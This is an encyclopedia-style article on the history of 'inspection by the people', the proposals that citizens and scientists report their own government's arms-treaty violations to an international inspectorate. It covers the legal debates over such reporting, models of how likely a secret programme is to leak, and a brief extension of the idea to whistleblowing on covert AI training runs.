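# Inspection by the people: citizens and scientists as reporters of violations of arms and AI agreements

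## What inspection by the people is and where the idea came from

Inspection by the people is a proposal for checking whether governments keep arms-control treaties. A small group of mostly American scholars developed it between the mid-1950s and the late 1960s. Under their proposal, a disarmament treaty would oblige citizens, especially scientists and engineers, to report their own government's violations to an international inspectorate, which would protect those who came forward. The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea in the early 1990s as "societal verification", his general term for checking compliance through the community at large as well as through instruments and official inspectors. Since 2024, researchers studying how states could verify limits on AI development have proposed related measures, including whistleblowing.

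### What inspectors look for, and what they miss

Verification normally begins with declarations. Each party to a treaty lists the weapons, factories and stores that the treaty covers, and the other parties then check whether the list is true and complete. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, distinguishes two ways of checking by whether the other side has to let anyone in. A state can watch from outside with its own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. Or the treaty can provide for on-site inspection, where a state admits foreigners to visit installations, count and measure. Physical inspection, instruments, records and overhead imagery make up technical verification.

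Inspectors can count the missiles at a declared site, but an undeclared site is much harder to inspect because they have to find it first. In January 1957, Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, began studying how far inspection could cope with this problem. For the resulting book, *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), he used the United States as his test case, asked specialists to assess one inspection method or weapon component each, and set up three "evasion teams" to invent ways of cheating.

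Some methods looked effective. Instruments could detect nuclear explosions and high-altitude missile tests, and making gyroscopes for long-range missiles required machine tools that only a limited number of factories could produce. Other methods had serious gaps. Aerial photographs showed factories and troop concentrations, but Walter Levison, who assessed them, likened the search for underground launching sites to looking for manhole covers from 50,000 feet. Melman estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any one of the world's larger land areas, and that a government could hide their direct cost, $400 million to $800 million over two years, in its budget. Well-stocked radio shops sold the kinds of parts used in guidance computers.

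Weapons a government had hidden before the inspectors arrived posed an even harder problem. Two of Melman's contributors tried to estimate the past output of a factory in the American Midwest from the physical inputs it had used, and found that their error could well exceed the margin allowed in a check on declared weapons. Melman considered the problem of confirming a declared stockpile largely unsolved.

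Portnoy later described the same pattern by tracing a weapon from research and development through testing and production to deployment. Seismometers and satellites are good at detecting tests and large deployments. Research and production happen indoors, and Portnoy cited the argument that no conceivable amount of on-site inspection could cover every building that might house them. But a sophisticated weapon needs skilled people to develop it and many people to produce it.

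A disguised factory may give a satellite nothing unusual to photograph, but the people who work in it know something about it, and inspection by the people seeks out that knowledge. Bansak (2012), in a short history of the idea for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls this "non-physical" inspection, in contrast to physical inspection. The abstract of RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes it as seeking violations "in people, not in places". Inspectors still have to visit the place that a report identifies, and Melman insisted that no method of inspection could succeed unless the inspectorate had the power to follow up suspicious evidence.

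### From Szilard to Szilard, 1946 to 1961

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea of inspection by the people to 1946, when the physicist Leo Szilard published an essay on whether an inspection system could avert an arms race. Szilard belonged to the movement of scientists that grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb.

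Two people made worked-out proposals about ten years later. Lewis Bohn wrote a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. The reference list in Rotblat's *Societal Verification* (1993) dates the memorandum to 1956. Melman reached the same conclusion in his Columbia study. Portnoy puts both proposals in the late 1950s and says that the two men worked independently, which suggests that the weaknesses of physical inspection led more than one careful reader in the same direction.

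Melman's version gave the scheme its name. He wanted the treaty to make reporting an explicit duty. He also wanted the inspectorate to have guaranteed airtime and newspaper space to explain the treaty, and the public to have a way to reach the inspectorate that the government could not block unnoticed. He included an opinion poll from six countries, in which most people said they favoured the duty. Bohn set out his own version at length in "Non-Physical Inspection Techniques", a chapter in the 1961 book *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the book followed an issue of the Academy's journal *Dædalus*.

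By then the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had drafted a revised United Nations Charter, in *World Peace Through World Law*, that included a duty to report violations to a UN Inspection Service. Szilard returned to the subject in 1961 in *The Voice of the Dolphins*, a work of fiction about how the world might disarm. In the book, informants could go to an office with their families, make a statement and receive asylum, and they could collect a million dollars, tax-free, from the government they had accused. Rotblat, an admirer, called the book quixotic.

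### Khrushchev's answer

Melman had not expected much help from Soviet citizens. He doubted that they could dissent from their government without fear of serious reprisal, and he thought that unless this changed, inspection in the Soviet Union would depend almost entirely on the inspectorate's own work. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, nonetheless publicly accepted the idea of inspection by the people.

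In September 1959 Khrushchev proposed to the UN General Assembly that all states abolish their armed forces within four years. Time reported in *The United Nations The Old Songs* that the plan went far beyond anything Western governments had expected. When he returned to New York a year later, a scientist asked him during a question-and-answer period whether he would agree to turn the whole population into an inspection force, with people in every country learning to detect violations and report them to an international agency. Khrushchev accepted on behalf of the Soviet government and added, "I am ready to undersign such a proposal at any time." The *New York Times* printed the exchange on 27 September 1960, and Portnoy reproduced it in a footnote.

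Nothing seems to have followed Khrushchev's answer. Portnoy found no hint of inspection by the people in a 1968 book by D. W. Wainhouse that tried to cover every verification procedure raised in disarmament negotiations since the Second World War. Eleven years after Khrushchev's answer, Portnoy still thought the only accurate way to learn how governments would respond was to propose the scheme to them.

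The circumstances partly explain the silence. The negotiators had no forum in which to discuss the offer. The U.S. State Department's *Official Report of the U.S. Delegation* shows that the ten-nation disarmament committee in Geneva held its last session on 28 June 1960, and its successor did not meet until March 1962. Americans were also suspicious of Khrushchev. The blog This Day in the 60s, in *September 28, 1960* (2006), summarises that day's lead editorial in the *New York Times*, which judged his sincerity by what his diplomats were doing in Vienna. They were opposing detailed rules for safeguards and inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear plants.

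The editorial had a point. Khrushchev had agreed to a principle in reply to a question, with no text in front of him. An inspectorate free to receive letters from Soviet citizens and act on them would have been much more intrusive than the safeguards his diplomats were resisting. So the remark is weak evidence of what the Soviet Union would have signed. It does count against the critics who assumed the Soviet Union would refuse, because nobody appears to have tested the offer.

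### Satellites, and two late defenders

Interest faded during the 1960s, and accounts differ on the cause. Rotblat blames the collapse of "general and complete disarmament", the UN programme for abolishing national armed forces, along with a worsening Cold War and a weakening United Nations. Al-Sayed and colleagues point first to American worries about spying, and then to reconnaissance aircraft and satellites, which governments developed in secret and kept to themselves. Bansak also cites satellites. An internal paper on the website of the NRO, the US spy satellite agency, says that as satellites succeeded, interest in other sources of intelligence declined, as did funding for them. The paper is about intelligence systems rather than reporting by citizens, but the same thing could plausibly have happened to verification.

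Satellites did not fill the gap that Melman had found, because they still could not show what went on inside a factory. But they allowed governments to write treaties that could be checked without seeing inside one. The first US–Soviet agreements on strategic arms, in 1972, limited missile launchers, which a satellite can count.

Two academics kept working on the idea in the meantime. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, published "Popular Inspection of Disarmament Processes" in 1967. It reported a Norwegian opinion survey and included the suggestion that every household receive a free transistor radio tuned to the inspectorate's wavelength. Portnoy's paper came out in 1971, during the strategic arms negotiations. Both superpowers were then working on missiles that carry several warheads, each able to fly to a different target (MIRVs). A satellite photograph cannot show how many warheads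 a missile has. An inspector would have to stand within a few feet of the missile to count them, and the owner could swap the warheads before the visit. Portnoy suggested using national technical means to verify a ban on testing such missiles, and citizens' reports for extra assurance that nobody was deploying them. The agreements of 1972 left MIRVs unrestricted.

More useful than the MIRV scheme, at this distance, is Portnoy's list of what any such system needs. He named four conditions, and said that Galtung had drawn up a similar list:

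1. Enough people must be willing to report a violation.
2. They must have a ready and secure means of reaching the authority that receives reports.
3. They must know about the violation, which requires both that a willing person is likely to come across it and that this person recognises it for what it is.
4. The authority must be able to find out whether a report is true.

Portnoy expected the first condition to be the hardest to meet. He thought the ordinary post would be enough to meet the second. He thought the third depended on how many weapons the treaty left in place and on teaching people what to look for, since a worker who machines one part of a rocket may not know it is for a rocket. On the fourth, he complained that several earlier advocates had noticed the danger of false and ambiguous reports but that none had tried to solve it.

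Strength in one condition can sometimes make up for weakness in another. If ten thousand people know of a violation, only a few of them need to be willing to speak. But strength in the other conditions cannot make up for failing the fourth, because an inspectorate that cannot tell true reports from false ones gains nothing from receiving more of them. Portnoy feared that a steady flow of doubtful reports would cause one international crisis after another until the treaty broke down.

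### Rotblat's revival

Rotblat had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found Pugwash, a movement that brings scientists from different countries together to discuss disarmament. He published his first article on societal verification in 1992 and the book chapter a year later. By then the Cold War had ended, and inspectors had recently discovered that Iraq had run undeclared nuclear activities for years, most of them outside the scope of routine IAEA inspections.

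Rotblat's aim was narrower than Melman's, because he wanted to abolish only nuclear weapons, but it required stricter verification. He argued that technical verification was already good enough to police cuts down to a few per cent of existing arsenals. For non-nuclear weapons, people generally accepted a system that was 90 to 95 per cent effective. That would not be enough for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, because a state that kept even a few warheads might be able to blackmail all the others. Rotblat looked to citizens to detect violations that technical verification would miss.

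Rotblat did not fully answer the objection that the smaller a violation is, the fewer people need to know about it. Portnoy had pointed out that neither superpower could build enough extra missiles to upset a balance of more than a thousand on each side without many thousands of its citizens knowing, but that a handful of scientists and politicians might evade a total ban with three or four warheads small enough to fit into suitcases. Rotblat replied, in effect, that nuclear technology requires many specialists and complex facilities, even to keep a concealed arsenal in working order. Much of the case for Rotblat's version depends on which of them is right about how many people a small violation would involve.

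Rotblat also distinguished between reports from the general public and reports from people inside the relevant professions and industries, which the earlier writers had tended to treat as one. Both are easily confused with open-source monitoring and espionage, which are separate sources of information.

| | Who supplies the information | How they come to have it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
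| Citizen's reporting | Any member of the public | They come across signs of a violation | The inspectorate |
| Whistleblowing | An insider, who works in or supplies the secret programme | They have direct knowledge of part of it | The inspectorate |
| Open-source monitoring | Researchers outside the programme, often in another country | They study public records, commercial satellite images and published data | Usually the public |
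| Espionage | An agent of a foreign state | They collect it in secret for that state | That state's intelligence service |

These categories overlap. Much of what Rotblat wrote about whistleblowing concerns scientists who watch other scientists by keeping a register of experts and noting who had changed jobs or stopped publishing. This is closer to open-source monitoring than to an insider's disclosure. Espionage, which Portnoy counted among a state's "national means", is harder to separate from whistleblowing. A spy and a whistleblower may disclose the same fact, but the spy serves a single foreign state, while the whistleblower would report to a body that their own government had agreed to, under a treaty that required them to report. Rotblat admitted that the stigma of spying would still put off many well-meaning people, though he expected it to disappear once the law authorized reporting.

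Around 2012 the US State Department took an interest in an altered form of the idea. Bansak quotes Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting under secretary for arms control, on a future in which citizens could help detect possible treaty violations through sensors in their mobile phones. She warned of technical, legal and political barriers. This version demands much less of citizens than Melman's or Rotblat's, since someone whose phone registers a tremor need not know a secret or betray one. In a debate in the *Bulletin*, Ibrahim (2013) wanted to go further in the same direction, tying societal verification to the incentives of trade and supply chains to keep it as far from arms-control politics as possible.

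The original version was proposed once more in 2017, during the negotiation of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Zia Mian and two colleagues suggested a "Rotblat clause" that would have provided for societal verification and protected those who took part, but the negotiating states did not agree to it. According to Al-Sayed and colleagues, open-source monitoring by non-governmental groups, most of them Western, has flourished instead since Rotblat wrote.

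### The terms of the AI case

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. Many specialised chips, usually in a data centre, adjust them step by step over weeks or months. Compute is the amount of calculation in the run, counted in arithmetic operations. More compute generally allows a more capable model, so regulators can use it as a rough guide to which runs deserve attention. They set a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at $10^{25}$ operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk and requires its developer to notify the European Commission.

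If one chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, ten thousand chips perform $4 \times 10^{18}$ a second and reach $10^{25}$ operations in $2.5 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, or about 29 days. A thousand chips would need more than nine months for the same run. Somebody who wanted to hide the run could therefore use fewer chips and take longer, up to a point.

A covert training run is one that an agreement forbids or requires the parties to declare, and that somebody hides from the other parties. As with Portnoy's MIRVs, satellite photographs don't reveal the secret, but some insiders know it. The photographs can show a large data centre, but not what the chips inside are computing. This is a large part of why papers on verifying AI agreements have, since 2024, listed whistleblowers alongside chips, power supplies and inspections.

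As of October 2026, no international agreement in force limits the training of AI models or requires states to declare training runs to one another. The EU's AI Act binds developers who put models on the European market but does not cap the size of a training run. A covert training run, in the strict sense of one that violates such an agreement, is therefore still hypothetical.

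## A legal duty to report, and its conflict with secrecy laws

In most countries, an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret missile factory would be committing a serious crime. The advocates of inspection by the people wanted the law to require the engineer to report it instead, but they drafted this requirement in different ways. Rotblat reprints the clauses by Clark and Sohn and by Bohn, and the table shows them alongside the other proposals.

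| | What the individual does | What the government must do | What the reporter receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melman | Citizens have an "explicit obligation" to report violations | Give the inspectorate airtime and newspaper space | The inspectorate's automatic protection, which could include help in moving abroad |
| Clark and Sohn | Any person with any information about a violation must report it immediately | Never penalise anyone, directly or indirectly, for supplying information | Rewards, and asylum for the whole family, under rules that the UN General Assembly makes |
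| Bohn | Anyone who keeps a violation secret from the control agency commits a crime | Pass the criminal laws and publicise them; failing to publicise them is itself a major violation | Financial and other rewards |
| Szilard | Informants can go to an office and make a statement | Pay the informant who accuses it | Asylum and a million dollars, tax-free, which the informant returns if the information proves wrong |
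| Rotblat | Citizens have a right and a civic duty to report | Write both into national law, as a clause of the treaty requires | Expenses, and perhaps more in some cases |

Clark and Sohn wrote the broadest duty. It binds "any person", so a visiting foreigner has the same obligation as a citizen. It applies however minor the violation or weak the information, and the word "immediately" leaves no time to check whether a suspicion is correct. An engineer who suspected a violation could not excuse silence by citing a lack of proof. The duty would therefore produce many weak reports.

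Bohn was the most explicit about punishing people who did not report violations. Melman did not say what would happen to them. He thought legal systems outside the existing national ones might have to deal with violations, but left the design of those systems to lawyers. Partan (1965), in *Individual Responsibility under a Disarmament Agreement in American Law*, describes another of Clark and Sohn's draft treaties, in which a world assembly would define the acts and omissions for which individuals were responsible, and a United Nations attorney-general would prosecute offenders in regional UN courts.

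Threatening people with punishment can also make them hide more. Partan reports that Roger Fisher of Harvard Law School made this argument in a 1964 study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Fisher pointed out that arms limits are often vague, so an official may honestly think an activity is allowed and still fear that a court will disagree. That official will keep the activity as secret as possible. Bohn's scheme has a similar weakness, because it makes both the violation and its concealment crimes. Someone who works in a secret factory for a year before deciding to report it has committed both. The Clark–Sohn ban on penalties would not clearly help, since it protects people from punishment for supplying information and does not mention what they did beforehand. None of these clauses contains an amnesty for insiders who come forward, which would solve the problem.

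### Paying for information

Portnoy found it hard to imagine how anyone would deliver a reward like Szilard's, or protect the informant's right to leave, if the accused government was hostile. A government that denies the violation has a strong reason to refuse to pay. An inspectorate could pay from its own funds into an account abroad, but the informant would have to leave the country to use it.

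Rotblat accepted that payment might be a useful inducement in some cases, but he thought people should report because they felt morally obliged to, and he worried that rewards could encourage false reports. Szilard's refund takes the profit out of a report that turns out to be false, but a person with a weak suspicion still risks nothing worse than returning the money. Rotblat suggested penalties for deliberately false information. These would deter liars, but if an inspectorate used them freely, they would also frighten off honest people who were unsure of what they had seen.

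### What the duty is meant to achieve

Rotblat's clause is mainly intended to ensure that telling an international body about a violation is no longer treason, because the reporter's own national law would require it. He did not think this was asking much of governments, since the new law would only back a promise they had already made on their citizens' behalf. He found it surprising that nobody had done this before.

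The duty also makes it a violation to suppress reports, which an inspectorate may find easier to detect than a hidden weapon. A government might conceal a factory well and still give itself away by opening letters to the inspectorate or arresting someone who wrote one. Portnoy argued that evidence of such suppression would itself indicate a violation, and that the inspectorate could make informal spot checks for it. The treaty has to protect reporting explicitly, because otherwise the government can prosecute the reporter under its secrecy law and correctly say that the treaty allows it. The government could also bring an unrelated charge, such as tax fraud. Clark and Sohn's ban on "indirect" penalties would cover that case, but the inspectorate would have to prove the real motive.

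Portnoy expected a further benefit even if nobody ever sent a report. A government planning to cheat needs the cooperation of many people, and a public campaign telling them to report violations would weaken that cooperation and leave officials unsure what the real policy was. He quotes Ithiel de Sola Pool, who contributed to the same 1961 book as Bohn and thought such publicity should mainly aim to commit the governments that issued it. This is the best argument for Bohn's insistence on publicity, although a cynical government could run the campaign and cheat anyway.

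### What reached the treaty texts

Partan compares what the 1962 American and Soviet plans for general and complete disarmament required of individuals. The American outline called on each state to pass laws imposing obligations on people and organisations, with penalties for violations. The Soviet draft required states to criminalise any attempt by individuals or organisations to rebuild nuclear weapons. Both plans would have punished people for violating the treaty, but in Partan's reading neither clearly obliged individuals to look beyond the commands of their own government. The Soviet draft therefore did not take up inspection by the people, although Khrushchev had said about two years earlier that he was ready to sign an agreement on it. This makes it less likely that he meant the remark as a negotiating position.

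The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty, would require individuals to report violations and give those who do so a right to protection. A group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament campaigners published it in 1997 and revised it in 2007. Governments have circulated it at the United Nations but have never negotiated on it.

The best opportunity to create a legal duty to report came with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. A UN working group that helped prepare the negotiations listed citizen reporting as a possible verification measure, along with inspections, sensors and satellite photography. During the talks, *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017) proposed a Rotblat clause. It would have required states to pass laws obliging all citizens to report possible prohibited activities and protecting those who did. Mian and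 colleagues expected reports from scientists and technicians to be especially valuable for exposing weapons research.

The negotiators adopted a more conventional rule. Article 5 of the treaty requires each party to take "all appropriate legal, administrative and other measures", including criminal penalties, to prevent and suppress prohibited activities by people under its jurisdiction. As in the plans of 1962, this duty falls on the state, and people are not required to report the state's own violations.

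Philippe and Mian, in *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification*, later moved the proposal from the treaty to national law. They suggest that a state giving up its nuclear weapons should enact a Rotblat clause as one of the national measures under Article 5. The law would include a public right to know, an obligation to report any activity of concern, and protection for whistleblowers. They cite Ireland's Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2019 as a law that penalises omissions as well as acts, though they do not claim that it contains a duty to report. This approach does not require amending the treaty, but each state decides for itself whether to pass the law, and a state that intends to cheat is the least likely to do so. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so none has yet had reason to pass such a law.

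Other arms treaties in force seem to follow the pattern of Article 5. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires states to make it a crime for people under their jurisdiction to do what the treaty forbids, but it does not require a chemist to tell the inspectorate that the government is making nerve gas. No major arms treaty appears to require individuals to report their government's violations.

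### People with contradictory orders

Portnoy doubted that a criminal penalty for silence would produce many reports. Drawing on Galtung, he argued that people whose government gives them contradictory orders will usually do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seem to justify the violation.

An insider also risks a real penalty for breaking the secrecy laws but only a nominal one for ignoring the duty to report. Partan quotes the lawyer Louis Henkin, whose 1958 study of arms control in American law was a companion to Melman's book. Henkin thought that a person who violated an arms agreement in collusion with the American authorities "would hardly be prosecuted", even if the agreement remained part of the criminal law. A government that will not prosecute people for building its forbidden weapons will not prosecute others for keeping quiet about them.

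Partan replied that Henkin had treated the government as a single actor. He described a case between a private crime and a settled national policy, in which part of a government begins a violation that other parts would oppose. If the public supports the treaty, a law that those opponents can use might settle the dispute before the violation becomes policy. Punishing those responsible might also help the government persuade the treaty's other parties to treat the matter as closed.

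This reply is convincing when one ministry runs the programme without the rest of the cabinet knowing, but less so when the head of government ordered it. Partan also observed that dissenters inside a government are usually better at blocking action than at forcing it. That suggests the law would work better at protecting engineers who report than at punishing those who stay silent. The state has to bring a prosecution to punish an engineer's silence, but if the courts are reasonably independent, one prosecutor or judge who refuses to go along may be enough to save an engineer who has spoken.

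Portnoy argued that legal duties matter less than whether people believe the treaty is good for them and their country. If they do, patriotism becomes a reason to report a violation.

### Secrets that remain lawful

The United States and the Soviet Union both had laws that severely punished anyone who disclosed national security information. Portnoy noted that repealing or changing these laws would still leave reporters exposed to social ostracism and informal repression. Full repeal is unrealistic because most arms treaties leave a country with weapons it may lawfully keep secret. If a treaty allows a thousand missiles and an engineer reports another fifty, the report may well reveal something about the lawful thousand, such as how the army moves and guards them.

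Portnoy's proposal sharpened this conflict, because he wanted to send reports about one country to a rival power, which would check them against its own intelligence. He acknowledged the objection that this could expose legitimate military operations. He replied that satellites and hard-to-find missile submarines had made the old concern with military secrecy obsolete, and that deterrence required each side to know roughly what the other had. This is a good answer for the number of missiles, but not for warhead designs or launch codes, which deterrence does not require a rival to know.

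The conflict would be smaller under the treaty Rotblat had in mind. Once nuclear weapons were illegal everywhere, the weapons laboratories would close or convert to other work, and the legitimate secrecy around their research would end. A newly classified weapons project would then be suspicious in itself. Governments would still have good reason to keep old bomb designs secret.

One compromise is to keep the secrecy laws but exempt reports of violations to the inspectorate. To be workable, the exemption would have to cover reasonable mistakes, because someone who reports a lawful programme in good faith has disclosed a real secret, and there is no violation to excuse it. Clark and Sohn's ban on penalties covers information "with respect to any violation", so a strict court might decide that it does not protect that person.

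An exemption from secrecy laws would also have to depend on who receives the information. Rotblat gave three examples of how states punish people who put humanity above national law: the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the long imprisonment of the Israeli technician Mordechai Vanunu, and the execution of the Rosenbergs. The Rosenbergs do not belong with the others, because an American court convicted them of conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, which is espionage. No government is likely to accept an exemption that would have protected them.

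### What the American Constitution would allow

Partan examined how far the United States could bind individuals to a disarmament agreement. Much of his reasoning about individual obligations in general also applies to a duty to report. He saw no serious obstacle to the agreement itself, since the Supreme Court had never held an international agreement unconstitutional. But the Court had made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot free the government from constitutional limits.

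There were also precedents for making Americans give information to an international body. Under a treaty and an act of Congress, a joint US–Canadian commission can take sworn evidence and ask an American court to compel witnesses to attend. Henkin thought Congress could give arms inspectors similar powers. A duty to report unasked goes further than a duty to answer a summons, and some insiders could comply only by incriminating themselves. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to do that, so the law would probably need to grant immunity to anyone whose report amounted to a confession.

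Fitting a reporting clause with other laws is more difficult. In the United States, courts apply some treaties, called "self-executing", without a further act of Congress. Such a treaty overrides earlier federal statutes that conflict with it. A self-executing ban on punishing people who report violations could therefore establish a right to report, overriding existing secrecy laws as soon as the treaty took effect. A duty to report that made silence a crime would be harder to establish, because on the prevailing view criminal law requires an act of Congress.

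That right would not be secure, however, because a later statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts, even if the United States then breaks its international obligations. If Congress came to support a secret weapons programme, it could pass a new secrecy law, and judges would normally have to apply it against people who reported the programme. But Congress would have to pass the law in public, so the other parties to the treaty could see it and judge what it meant.

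Melman saw a strong case for letting the international authority redefine what is illicit as weapons technology changes. He noted, but did not pursue, a further difficulty: each new definition would change what Americans had to report, without a vote in Congress. Partan found no precedent for a treaty that delegated this kind of rule-making. He thought that both this delegation and a treaty that Congress could not override were defensible under the existing Constitution, but he considered the arguments so open to dispute that he recommended an amendment to settle them. He also stressed that every other relevant country would need a similar study.

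### Sovereignty

Rotblat expected governments to object that a treaty requiring new national laws would infringe their sovereignty. He replied that states give up some sovereignty in every treaty, and pointed to the British House of Commons, which had accepted that European Community law took precedence over its own. Britain has since left the European Union, which shows that a state can also take back sovereignty it has given up.

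Treaties that require new national laws are common, and the prohibition treaty is one of them. Governments have more reason to object to what this law would do than to having to pass it. Portnoy summarized the critics' case as being that no major power is prepared to let its citizens decide for themselves when disloyalty is required. He suggested a compromise in which each government could veto what the inspectorate told its public, since the scheme only needs information to travel from the people to the inspectorate. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but a government could use the veto to keep people from learning what a violation looks like. Bohn would have had to give up much of his scheme, because he wanted to treat a lack of publicity as a major violation.

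Rotblat thought pressure from other states would overcome the remaining resistance. If nearly every country had accepted a ban on nuclear weapons with a reporting clause, a country that refused to join would in effect be announcing that it wanted the bomb, and would face sanctions and strict import controls. This might persuade a state like Iraq, Rotblat's example, but it does not explain how the largest powers would come to accept the clause in the first place.

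### A society of informers

Governments need people to carry out treaty violations, so reporting a government usually means reporting colleagues too. Portnoy summarised the original idea as having people report violations "by their governments and their neighbors". A law that punishes people for not reporting could give the police a pretext to question everyone who had worked near a suspect. It could also give a resentful colleague an easy way to cause harm, and rewards for reporting would make that more tempting.

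Portnoy thought the Soviet tradition of citizens helping to enforce the law might encourage reporting there, and he cited studies of comrades' courts and volunteer people's guards. A civil libertarian could object that being used to informing on one another does not prepare people to report their government's violations to outsiders, and that a new duty to inform might give the authorities another means of control.

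Rotblat acknowledged that people deeply dislike informing on others. Children will not tell on their brothers and sisters, and trade unionists ostracise members who disclose unfair practices. These examples count against his hope that changing the law would remove the stigma, since schoolchildren look down on telling tales even when school rules require it.

His better answer was that people already combine loyalties to family, profession and nation, and could add a loyalty to mankind because a nuclear war would threaten them all. Since this argument depends on the size of the danger, it supports a duty to report a hidden nuclear weapon much better than it supports the Clark–Sohn duty, which extends to every regulation made under a general disarmament plan.

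The danger of informers would also be smaller if the law imposed a duty to report but no punishment for silence. Omitting the punishment would make little difference, since a government that was violating the treaty would not enforce it anyway. People who reported violations could still answer a charge of treason by pointing out that the law required them to report.

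## How many people a secret programme needs, and what follows from the number

Melman based his case for inspection by the people on the size of the workforce. A government can disguise a factory or hide its cost in the budget, but it cannot build several hundred long-range missiles without employing thousands of people, and any of them might talk. The same reasoning would apply to a covert training run if enough people had to know about it. The chance that someone reports a violation depends on how many people know of it and how likely each of them is to come forward.

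### Melman's arithmetic

Melman estimated the labour needed to build a missile force from the price of a missile. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to produce in quantity. He treated the whole sum as payment for labour at $5 an hour, including overheads, which gave 400,000 hours per missile, or 200 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. He put a decisive force at 200 to 400 missiles, assuming that only about half of those launched would reach their targets. The force would therefore take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years to build.

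He expected a government evading a treaty to need about two years, because production would take at least that long and leaders frightened enough to attempt evasion would not want to wait longer. On that schedule, the programme would employ 20,000 to 40,000 people full time.

The estimate is too low in that it leaves out research, new factories and the warheads. But it includes the labour that went into raw materials, bought-in components and electricity, so it counts miners and power-station workers who have no idea that the missiles exist. Melman claimed only that his figures gave the order of magnitude.

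He inferred from the size of the workforce that "defection by even one man" would reveal the programme. The work also needed people from almost every skilled industrial, technical and scientific occupation, so the organisers could not recruit from one close-knit trade. The inspectorate would need to discover only a few of the many points at which the organisers had to keep the secret.

### The chance of at least one report

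Suppose that $n$ people know about a violation, and that each of them reports it with probability $p$, independently of the others. One person stays silent with probability $1-p$, and all of them stay silent with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one report is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

To include time, let each person have the same small chance of reporting at every moment, at a yearly rate $r$. The chance that one person stays silent for $T$ years is $e^{-rT}$, so for $n$ people

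$$P = 1-e^{-nrT}.$$

The danger to the programme depends only on $nT$, the number of people who know the secret multiplied by the number of years they know it. A thousand people who know for ten years are as dangerous as ten thousand who know for one.

The table assumes a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year for illustration. Nobody has measured the actual rate.

| People who know | Chance of a report within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 10 years |
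|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If all of Melman's 20,000 to 40,000 workers knew what they were building, the chance of a report within two years would be at least 98%. With 20,000 workers, the first report would come after six months on average, well before the missiles were ready. So Melman's inference works even if people are extremely reluctant to speak, provided the formula's assumptions hold.

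The formula gives the chance that someone makes a true report, but the inspectorate may not act on it. If inspectors follow up only one true report in ten, the effective rate is $r/10$, and with 50,000 people the chance of exposure within a year falls from 99.3% to 39%.

### Where the formula fails

Only people who understand what they are making should count towards $n$. Melman himself pointed out that American firms commonly kept workers ignorant of what their work was for, and that the Manhattan Project had done the same extensively. Portnoy cited an argument that a rocket has so many parts, and needs so many workers, that no government could keep every potential reporter out of its manufacture. He replied that the question was how many of those workers would be aware of the violation. If one in twenty of Melman's workers understood what they were making, $n$ would be 1,000 to 2,000, and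 the chance of a report within two years would drop to between 18% and 33%.

An inspectorate can recover some of this loss by teaching people what to look for. Melman wanted it to publish lists of warning signs, such as parts machined to the tolerances that missile gyroscopes require. A machinist who knew the list might recognise a forbidden part without knowing anything about the missile. Many ordinary jobs would also match the list, so raising $n$ this way would bring more false reports.

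Loyalty causes a deeper problem because people share it. The formula treats each worker's decision as a separate toss of a coin, but members of a nation at odds with its neighbours may all refuse for the same reason. Let $q$ be the chance that the whole group is unwilling to report. Then

$$P = (1-q)(1-e^{-nrT}),$$

and $P$ can never exceed $1-q$, however large the group. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody would ever report, and an even chance that each person reports at a rate of 2 in 10,000 a year. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000. But the chance of a report from 50,000 people within a year is now 50%, and adding another million people would not raise it.

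Melman found an example in his own research. When Britain governed Palestine, its soldiers, police and officials searched for the workshops of the Haganah, the Jewish underground army. Some of these workshops employed more than a hundred people. By Melman's account, the British found no more than 1% of the illegal arms, and the Haganah's leaders knew of no proven informer in their ranks. An inspectorate that a country had freely accepted might meet less resistance than the British did as foreign rulers, but a large number of participants does not guarantee an informer. Ithiel de Sola Pool, whom Portnoy quotes, thought that no inspection scheme was likely to succeed against a population united in deceiving the inspectors.

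Fear, like loyalty, can keep people silent. Melman accepted that a government ruling by terror might silence even people who resented its weapons programme. Since everyone in the programme faces the same police, their decisions about whether to report it are not independent in this case either.

Governments also choose their staff and watch them. The rate $r$ will probably be lower for a secret programme's staff than for the public, because the organisers will reject anyone who seems likely to talk. Melman observed that the armed forces already included people with many of the necessary technical skills, who were under military discipline. Bowen, quoted by Portnoy, doubted that selection would work well with scientists. He expected at least a few idealistic researchers to be weak links unless the government intimidated them or picked fanatical patriots, and he thought fanaticism and creative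 ability seldom went together. This was a judgement about character, and he gave no figures to support it.

A constant rate is also a simplification. Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) calls the process "memoryless", meaning that someone who has kept a secret for twenty years is as likely to reveal it next year as someone who learned it yesterday. In practice, the people most inclined to talk tend to do so early, leaving a more discreet group behind. The formula would then overstate the risk to a programme that has already survived a long time.

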